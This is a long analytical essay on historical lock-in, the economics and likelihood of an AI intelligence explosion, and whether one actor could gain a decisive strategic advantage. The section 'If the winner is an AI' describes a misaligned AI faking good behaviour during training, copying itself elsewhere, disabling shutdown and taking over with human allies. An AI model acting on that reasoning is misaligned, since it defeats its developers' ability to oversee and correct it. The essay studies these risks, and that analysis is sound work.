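Even if the defenders are right, their evidence suggests that early advantages fade. According to Voth, differences in income between countries in 1500 explain 20% of the differences in 1998. If that share kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, it would be about 4% after a thousand years and one part in ten million after five thousand. Some of the correlation may come from things like climate, which affect income in every period and needn't fade, but no early event would be responsible for that part of the correlation.

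There have also been reversals. China and the Islamic world once led Europe in technology, and the sugar islands of the Caribbean were among the most prosperous places on earth. South Korea and Italy were poor two generations ago. But according to the review on MacAskill's website, it is an open question whether persistent effects usually weaken, stay constant or grow over time. We also can't extend a result about five centuries to a million years, which is 2,000 times longer.

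### Whether slavery had to end

MacAskill has to show path dependence as well as persistence. His main example is the abolition of slavery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) to argue that abolition was contingent. Many people in Britain had long disliked slavery, but they began to campaign against it only in the 1780s. Brown gives much of the credit for this change to the American Revolution. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way to claim moral superiority. Quakers and a few other committed people used this opportunity to build a movement. Without the war, or without the Quakers, the movement might have started much later or failed.

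The best-known rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when the Caribbean plantations lost their value to British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Drescher's reply weakens the economic explanation, but other forces might have produced abolition sooner or later whatever the Quakers did. Newspapers, mass petitions and evangelical religion were all spreading, and enslaved people were rebelling, most successfully in Haiti.

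Brown's evidence is mainly about when and how the British campaign began. MacAskill makes a bolder claim, that without abolitionist campaigns slavery might not just have ended later, but could still be legal and widespread in a world with today's technology. This claim has some support. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used forced labour on an enormous scale, so industry does not require free workers. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon restored it in 1802, so abolition was reversible.

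Britain used its navy and treaties to press other countries into ending the slave trade, so the countries that later abolished slavery were not acting independently. The spread of abolition therefore doesn't count much against MacAskill's view that it was contingent. Its timing does look contingent. It is much harder to know whether slavery could have survived everywhere until now, because there is only one world history to look at.

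### "Early plasticity, later rigidity"

MacAskill also sees a general pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". He compares society to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. In China, many philosophical schools competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought period, which ended in the third century BC. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, ideological change was still possible but much harder. MacAskill believes the whole world is now in a stage like the Hundred Schools period.

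Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill never provides a measure of plasticity. Without one, it is hard to say whether the present is unusually plastic, and Schliesser notes that MacAskill himself elsewhere describes modern culture as homogeneous. The objection seems right insofar as the pattern is meant to be a finding about history. In hindsight, we can easily call a period plastic because a surviving tradition began then, and forget the many periods of upheaval that left nothing behind.

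Schliesser adds that historians also call the age of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period. He thinks the absence of an empire helped keep many values alive, and accuses MacAskill of ignoring institutions and treating technology as what determines lock-in. If he is right about empires, openness depends on how power is divided rather than on how old a civilisation is, and it can return when an empire breaks up. Chinese history fits this fairly well. After decades of foreign pressure, the state stopped examining its officials on the Confucian classics in 1905, the last emperor abdicated in 1912, and the country's values became open to change again.

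He is less convincing when he says that writing creates variety and so doesn't narrow the range of values. MacAskill claims that writing lets an idea influence people for thousands of years, and writing can do this for a few ideas while also increasing the number of ideas in circulation.

In Pólya's urn, the mix of colours is easy to change early and hard to change later, because balls are added and never permanently removed. But in real societies, generations die and governments fall, and how rigid a society becomes depends partly on how often this happens.

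### Why past regimes ended

Finnveden and colleagues, writing for Forethought, list four things that have brought down governments or changed their values. The first is foreign intervention. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their native allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also influence a country without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

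A world government would face no foreign threats. Schliesser calls it utopian to expect the great powers to agree to anything like one. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that the powers could agree if enough of them wanted to. They add that a world government has only recently become technologically feasible, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

Ageing and death are another cause of political change. When a dictator dies, the successor may want something different, and in a democracy each generation of voters replaces the last. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both could be right if most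 dictators lose power for other reasons before they grow old, but regimes strong enough to outlast their founders change course mainly when those founders die.

New technology can also favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made them more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, or perhaps earlier if one group were already too powerful for any invention to threaten.

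Finally, regimes can fall to rebellion from within. Sometimes the army or the security forces lead the rebellion, or could stop it but don't. In other cases the rebels win even though the regime's supporters fight to defend it. To be safe, a ruler would therefore need both loyal supporters and enough strength to defeat everyone else.

Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could help to remove all four causes. Sandberg estimates that removing one of them adds only four years, but removing all four could add much more. Suppose each cause independently ends regimes at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, so that the average regime lasts ten years. Removing one cause raises the average to 13 years, a gain close to Sandberg's figure. Removing two raises it to 20 years, removing three raises it to 40, and with all four removed the regime never ends. The real causes are not independent, since an ageing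 leader may tempt the generals to rebel, but this doesn't make the gain from ending ageing alone a good guide to the gain from removing all four.

For the same reason, the record of fallen empires is weaker evidence against lasting stability than it looks. Every regime in that record faced foreigners, death, new technology and possible rebellion, so none of them shows what would happen to a regime that faced none of these. But the record doesn't show that such a regime would last. Finnveden and colleagues say their list of such threats may be incomplete. If they have missed something that ends one regime in a thousand each year, a regime safe from the other four would still last only about 1,000 years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep its total risk below about seven in ten million a year. Some five thousand years of written history are far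 too few to show whether any society could do that.

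## How likely and how large an intelligence explosion would be

In every regime in the historical record, people did the research. Economists have worked out what conditions would have to hold for the explosion Good predicted to follow once machines do the research, and in 2026 some of them tried to measure whether those conditions hold.

### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and other techniques that get more out of existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories to produce more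 chips.

Each loop has a built-in delay. Training a leading new model takes about three months, though fine-tuning an existing one is quicker. A new chip technology takes many months to reach factories and be used to make a large stock of chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect companies to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. They expect chip production to come last, partly because robotics has progressed slowly.

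An explosion might need only the software loop, or it might need two or all three loops, so it doesn't have to be sudden. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find fairly plausible, progress accelerates only once robots are building chip factories. It starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In another, a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain, and a slower explosion involving chips follows.

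### The threshold for a software explosion

Since the software loop has the shortest delay, much of the debate is about whether it could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also published by Forethought. Better software lets AI do more research, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work.

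Suppose AI does all the research, and that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the amount of research AI can do in a day, because twice as many copies fit on the same chips. Let r be the number of times the software doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. The next doubling of the software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did, but the workforce is twice as large. So it takes

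2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is above 1, this is less than 1, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

The table shows the total time needed when the first doubling takes a month.

| Doublings of software | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
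| 12 | 37 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 40 | 450 years | 40 months | 9 months |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and with r at 0.8 it takes 19% more. The effect is small at first but becomes enormous as the doublings accumulate. The last column can't be right all the way down, because by the fortieth doubling the software would have to double every eight hours, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that now take three months. These delays would limit the speed long before that unless AI found ways to shorten them.

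The threshold also doesn't fully determine the size of an explosion, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a large burst of progress if full automation gives it a fast enough start. AI progress is often measured in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, effective compute has recently doubled about every three months, so 12 doublings are about three years of progress at the recent pace. With r at 0.8 and a first doubling of one month, software research would take just over three years to complete those 12 doublings. If the first doubling took only ten days, it would take about one year, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

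### Estimates of probability and size

The evidence about r comes from the history of software. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in several fields, each doubling of research inputs led to between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) adjusts for other kinds of AI progress and for the fact that automation would increase only the thinking that goes into research. Its central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about 40% less time at the top.

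Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think it about 50% likely that the software loop alone would accelerate, because the range is so wide on both sides of the threshold. They raise this to 75% for software and chip technology together, since each doubling of hardware research has historically come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They give 90% for all three loops together, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which alone puts r at about 1. Any improvement in the robots' design would push r higher.

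These probabilities all apply only if AI has completely automated the work in question. They also leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the chance of an actual explosion must be lower.

The three guess that the first AI to match top human experts might need about 10²⁹ calculations to train. A human brain does perhaps 10²⁴ while learning, which suggests that software could become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain. They guess that it could then improve another ten-millionfold, for about a trillionfold in all. That would be roughly four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chips might add a factor of a million, and making more chips might add another factor of 100,000 using energy available on Earth. All of these limits are very uncertain, especially for software gains beyond the brain's efficiency, where there is no working example to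 measure.

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate on three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up from full automation, the value of r, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They concluded that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, but was unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten. Ten years of progress at the recent pace is 40 doublings, or about a trillionfold improvement, which is almost all the improvement thought to be possible in software. The estimate counts only software gains after full automation, and growth in the number of chips would add further progress.

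### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad expects growth to slow instead. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, the number of researchers needed to double the density of transistors on a chip rose about 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014.

This is true, but it doesn't put r below 1. An 18-fold rise is about four doublings of research effort, and transistor density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. Ideas became harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. Chip progress didn't explode, because better chips didn't automatically produce more chip researchers. In a fully automated laboratory, better software would automatically increase research effort, because the software would be doing the research.

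Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, such as in chess and weather forecasting. AI in general fits this pattern fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into one score, rises by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute doubles. Linear gains could still sustain an explosion if every extra point multiplied research productivity by the same factor, but whether it does is an empirical question.

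Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the simple model, which treats research as nothing but thinking. AI researchers also need to run experiments, which use a lot of computing power. In 2024, by one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Suppose labour and experiments count equally, and AI increases labour a millionfold while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. If one can partly replace the other, as in the Cobb–Douglas function that economists often use, research output rises a thousandfold. If both are essential, so that output is their harmonic mean, it slightly less than doubles.

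Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the prices of labour and compute, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes their results as inconclusive. A million AI researchers would presumably find ways to learn more from each experiment, which a fixed formula ignores, but they would still have to wait for the experiments they couldn't avoid.

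The same thing can happen between different parts of AI development. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this imbalance to produce "growth spurts" that stop when the part AI can't improve uses most of the resources. Some algorithms may also be useful only at large scale. In an extreme version, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which progress stops until somebody builds more chips.

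### Slow adoption outside the laboratory

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from diffusion, the adoption of those products by people and organisations. In their view, diffusion sets the pace, because organisations change slowly and are right to be careful where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity, for example, did little for productivity until about 40 years after the first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

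AI's record in business so far supports them. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

But slow adoption outside AI companies need not stop a software explosion, because these companies can use a new coding agent as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals or courts to trust it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to accelerate for the feedback loop to continue. Software and mathematics might then advance very quickly while most other work changed slowly, at least until the narrow systems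 discovered methods that could be used more widely.

Adoption does affect the feedback loops that depend on chips, because companies will have less money to buy them if customers are slow to pay for AI. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts most against a rapid transformation of the economy, and less against a short burst of progress inside a few laboratories. Such a burst could still change the balance of power, even if AI spread slowly through the economy.

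### Measurements from 2026

People still do much of AI research, so doubling the efficiency of AI software does not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities: how much efficiency improves with research effort, how much AI capability improves with efficiency, and how much research effort grows with AI capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

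They take the first quantity to be 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

Almost nobody has measured the third quantity directly, so their estimate of it is rough. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. With that figure, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. If companies doubled their research effort by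 other means, the feedback would eventually turn this into about 2.3 doublings of efficiency and then stop.

Other figures in the same paper can reverse this result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold, as one estimate suggests, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But the 9% depends on the fourfold gain, which is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in another survey, each point added only about 4%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably growing. In a note for the research organisation METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Their paper is decent evidence that the loop wasn't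 sustaining itself over this period, but weak evidence about 2027.

More investment could also make up the difference. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and in a fuller version of the model the strengths of these loops add together. The economic loops would need to contribute about 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated their contribution, though they expect the economic loops to work more slowly.

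The share of AI research that AI carries out is a poor guide to how fast that research progresses. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, yet it has found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. Even if that 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the real effect could be larger.

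AI may also be taking over the easiest work first. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares AI agents to robots that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested a similar idea using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version from March 2026. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions. Human progress was also slow by then, at roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, so the test was demanding.

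In September 2026, more than 20 researchers drew a more worrying conclusion in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The group argues that fully automating AI R&D could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

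Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that in some of the modelling the researchers cite, progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress would then take about five weeks, less time than one large training run takes now. So either training would have to become much quicker or most of the gains would have to come from changes that don't require a new run. The researchers say an explosion is far from certain. According to Olson's *"Window for Action May Close" if AI Begins Improving Itself* (2026), they say it could be prevented by long training runs, limited compute, diminishing returns or difficulties with automation.

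### What forecasters expect

Experts disagree even about how to interpret the use of AI in research. At a workshop that the Georgetown research centre CSET held in July 2025, some saw it as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Their forecasts vary just as much, partly because they concern different events. In a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers cited by the Future of Life Institute, 53% thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely, with no date specified. The survey defined it as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years because AI had automated most research. In August 2025 METR asked for the probability that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters,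 people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI able to build its own successor without human help. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports some tentative extrapolations from the September paper, in which AI is automating months-long research projects by the middle of 2028.

Clark's event could happen without an explosion, because an AI might build its own successor even if each improvement is harder than the last. If his 60% and the 50% chance that a fully automated software loop would accelerate are both right, the combined chance is about 30%, before allowing for regulation, conflict or a shortage of chips. Together with METR's results, this suggests a chance of roughly one in ten to one in three that a software explosion begins by about 2030. The chance of some kind of explosion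 eventually should be considerably higher, because the chip loops would have time to start and, once started, are more likely than the software loop to accelerate.

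## The argument that an explosion would settle the future

An intelligence explosion is a change in what AI can do. To conclude that it would also settle the long-run future, one has to show that somebody would come out of it in charge and stay there. The argument has five steps:

1. Somebody leads when the explosion begins, and the leader's AI capability grows superexponentially.
2. Rivals cannot copy the leader's advances or catch up in time.
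3. The gap becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.
4. The holder, whether a group of people or an AI system, can make its position last.
5. The holder chooses to make it last.

If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three. So someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Whether the holder can make its position last depends on what institutions run by AGI could do, and has little to do with how quickly AGI arrived. Speed matters much more for the other steps.

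### From one machine to one country

The argument took shape in an online debate in late 2008 between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky thought one project's AI might improve so fast that nobody else could compete. Hanson, an economist, expected improvements to come in small pieces from many organisations, which would trade or copy them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the returns it expects from investment in AI, so that evidence such as the history of chess programs could count against one side. Economists do roughly this when they estimate whether each doubling of research effort doubles software efficiency.

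Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a technological or other lead sufficient for "complete world domination". He thought a project with a lead of a few months might have time to suppress its competitors and form a singleton, a single power with no superior or rival. Whether a few months is enough depends on the length of the takeoff, the rise to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists Bostrom's three cases: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one can be over in minutes. A three-month lead would be longer than a fast takeoff but only a tiny fraction of a slow one.

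A single project also starts very small. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) discusses an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano commented that even this increase would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed that a very fast change could give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

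In a more modest 2025 version of the argument, written for Forethought, MacAskill expects one country or a coalition of allies to become far more powerful than everyone else, even if no small group takes control. A country starts with trillions of dollars instead of a billion, so it needs a much smaller gain. MacAskill relies on superexponential growth to widen the gap between two rivals, and he leaves open how well this would work between countries that trade with each other and copy each other's inventions.

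### Who could outgrow whom

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could become dominant just by growing. It would then have a decisive advantage without having attacked anyone or broken any international norm.

Trade is the first difficulty. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If everyone had the same AI and the other 75% traded freely among themselves, they would form the larger economy and grow faster. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would reach a little over 70%. Britain's rise shows how much a technological lead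 can multiply an economy, but Britain never came close to producing half of world output.

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's economic output. But members of an alliance that tried to outgrow the rest of the world might fear that some of them would be excluded next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first alliance. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop them, since a shared ideology or AI-enforced promises could hold an alliance together, and a single country has a government that can prevent a faction from breaking away.

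No country can make everything it needs, either. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Suppose cutting off trade reduced every country's output by two-thirds. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. So the faster growth becomes, the less time a country loses by abandoning its trading partners. A country could also cut off trade gradually, without its output ever falling.

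How concentrated power becomes also depends on which feedback loops drive the explosion. In their Forethought paper on three such loops, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a software explosion to concentrate power most, because whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms could run it alone. The leader would probably be the United States, and perhaps a single American company. Once better chip technology becomes necessary, the leader would also need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that requires robots, mines and factories would spread power most widely and favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

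The argument is weaker because the three researchers also think the software loop is much less likely to accelerate on its own than together with the other two loops. So the explosion most likely to produce a single winner is also the least likely to happen. But if it does happen, it will probably come first, and its winner may be far ahead before differences in factory capacity matter.

### Copying during an explosion

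Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that could reason at length before answering, and published a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later and let anyone download it. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any AI they can buy access to, and customers can take robots and chips apart.

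A government that wanted to stop this would have to ban its companies from making some very profitable sales. Superintelligent AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to use German factories to build new kinds of robot. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. He concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He is unsure whether any country would do this, though a US-led alliance might by extending its existing controls on chip exports.

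Governments have tried to keep important technology from rivals before, with mixed results. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet built its first bomb four years after the United States. Secrets this important do get out, but rivals need time to use them, and an explosion could make that delay much more valuable to the country in the lead.

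The four months between o1 and R1 illustrate how much a lead could matter. When effective compute doubles every three months, a four-month lead gives the leader about 2.5 times as much effective compute as the follower. If AI progress became ten times as fast and copying still took four months, the leader would have about ten thousand times as much. If copying also became ten times as fast, the follower would be 12 days behind and the leader would again have about 2.5 times as much.

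Davidson and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about which of these is more realistic. In *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo argues that human engineers would still take months to reverse-engineer a new product, by which time it would be obsolete. He also expects fewer leaks, because no human would know the important secrets once AI was doing all the research. Davidson replies that AI would do the copying too, and that starting with a finished product is easier than starting with nothing. He agrees that spying would decline, but thinks rivals learn more from what companies sell and publish.

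Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree much less once they specify how good the follower's AI is. Kokotajlo accepts that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if the follower's AI is as good as the leader's, and Davidson accepts that copying could be too slow if it is six months behind. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, a six-month gap at the height of the explosion amounts to about a millionfold difference in effective compute. Davidson suggests that this might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast.

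The follower might still have access to the leader's AI. If two American companies had equally advanced AI, they would compete to sell their best systems to German manufacturers, who could use them to copy American products. A company with a monopoly would have a strong reason not to sell to them. So this step of the argument is much stronger for a single company, or for a government that controls its companies, than for a country with a competitive AI industry.

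### How large a lead would be decisive

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate from military history how large a technological lead would be decisive. He thought Germany in 1939 could have defeated the world of 1910, and that a 30-year lead would have been decisive at several times in the last 300 years. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should be as decisive. Since leads of about a year are normal in technology, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, even without a sudden jump in capability.

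The comparison with 1910 is weaker than it looks, because the Germany of 1939 relied on fuel, parts and trading partners that did not exist in 1910. Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious mistake. When everybody speeds up, a lead measured in years gets shorter. Suppose a company has 100 secret discoveries in a field that makes 100 discoveries a year, so that it is a year ahead. If the field speeds up to 3,000 discoveries a year, the same secrets put the company only 12 days ahead, and it would need 3,000 of them to stay a year ahead.

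A company can do this if it makes nearly all its discoveries itself, because its stock of secrets then grows as fast as its research does. If 90% of its new ideas come from public research, its lead, measured in years, mostly vanishes. A software explosion inside one laboratory is close to the first case, while ordinary fast progress, with many companies publishing and selling, is close to the second. But at the start of an explosion, most improvements still come from outside the leading project, and Grace points out that the rest of the world should then be improving about as fast as the project.

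A lead in software also has to become a lead in the physical world before rivals catch up. Davidson considers a company with a monopoly on the best AI. He estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. But if the company acquired $1 trillion of machines that could double in number every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. If doubling took a year, as Davidson once estimated for the period just after AGI, the company would need nine years, and its rivals would have caught up in software long before then. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because a software explosion would leave the company with AI far better than the first AGI.

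In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson says that rivals will have roughly equally good AI once the software explosion runs out of improvements. If industry then takes many years to grow, they have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, with the leader already controlling more than half of the most useful physical capital by the time its rivals' software is as good. This overlap seems to be the weakest part of the argument, since it requires factories and robots to multiply far faster than any industry has so far.

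A leader could also dominate by force instead of growth. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and one member of Grace's reading group suggested that it could have used them to take over the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have defeated it. Even a nuclear monopoly, then, was not clearly a decisive advantage, though a much larger stock of bombs might have made it one.

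### If the winner is an AI

The leading project may not control what it has built. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how an AI system could take power from its developers. Developers currently rely on people to notice when a model behaves badly, and then train it to behave differently. Those people stop being able to recognise bad behaviour as AI becomes more capable than they are. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals might behave well during training because it expects to have more freedom later. By the time anyone found out, it might have copied itself elsewhere and disabled the means of shutting it down.

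Speed makes this more dangerous. If AI improves slowly, developers may catch a weak system deceiving them and learn from the experience before they build a strong one. During an explosion, they could have only a few weeks between the two. An AI that took over the leading project would also inherit its lead over everybody else. Kokotajlo regards such a takeover as a more serious possibility than a human group deliberately conquering the world.

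Such a takeover could happen with human help rather than through a war between people and machines. The Spanish conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred men of their own, but many local people joined them, wrongly expecting to keep their position afterwards. In the reading group, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could similarly advise one side in a human war and be in charge when it ended. The diseases the Spanish brought also helped them, so technological superiority does not fully explain their success. Christiano thought an AI might do well against an unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets than the company was to get away with seizing theirs.

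### A century of decisions in ten years

An explosion could also affect the future by giving people too little time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace they expect by imagining that everything developed between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. In that decade, scientists test the first atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

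If everything sped up by the same amount, the same events would happen sooner. But in an intelligence explosion, people would still think, argue and learn to trust each other at the usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century at its normal pace with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help a great deal, but people would still have to understand the advice and persuade others to accept it.

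A rushed decision fixes the future only if people can't reverse it later, and compressing a century of progress into a decade leaves fewer chances to reverse it. A century contains 25 US presidential elections, while a decade contains two or three. If a government gave one person control of an automated army, the technology to make that control permanent might arrive before the next election. Compression also helps whoever is ahead, because rivals have less time to form an alliance and a government has less time to notice that one of its companies is about to outgrow it.

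### Why rulers would want stability

Rulers living through such a decade would have strong reasons to build institutions that prevent further upheaval. MacAskill mentions bioweapons that many people could make and extremely persuasive new ideologies. Widespread surveillance would help a government deal with both. A ruler with no ambition to rule forever might therefore build much of what permanent rule requires just to get through the next few years. New medicine could add a selfish motive, because rulers who expected to live indefinitely would be protecting their own future as well as their successors'.

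Slow change would produce some of the same dangers, but a government could deal with them one at a time and see how each response worked. During an explosion, it might face many at once, and mass surveillance would look like the safest response to all of them. So even if nobody pulled far ahead, the pace of change could encourage each government to entrench itself at home.

However, the upheaval that makes rulers want stability also makes it harder to achieve. For example, a surveillance system built in March might be useless against a technology invented in June. Fear could also push rulers to share power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the major powers might agree to stronger global government to manage dangerous technology and avoid racing each other.

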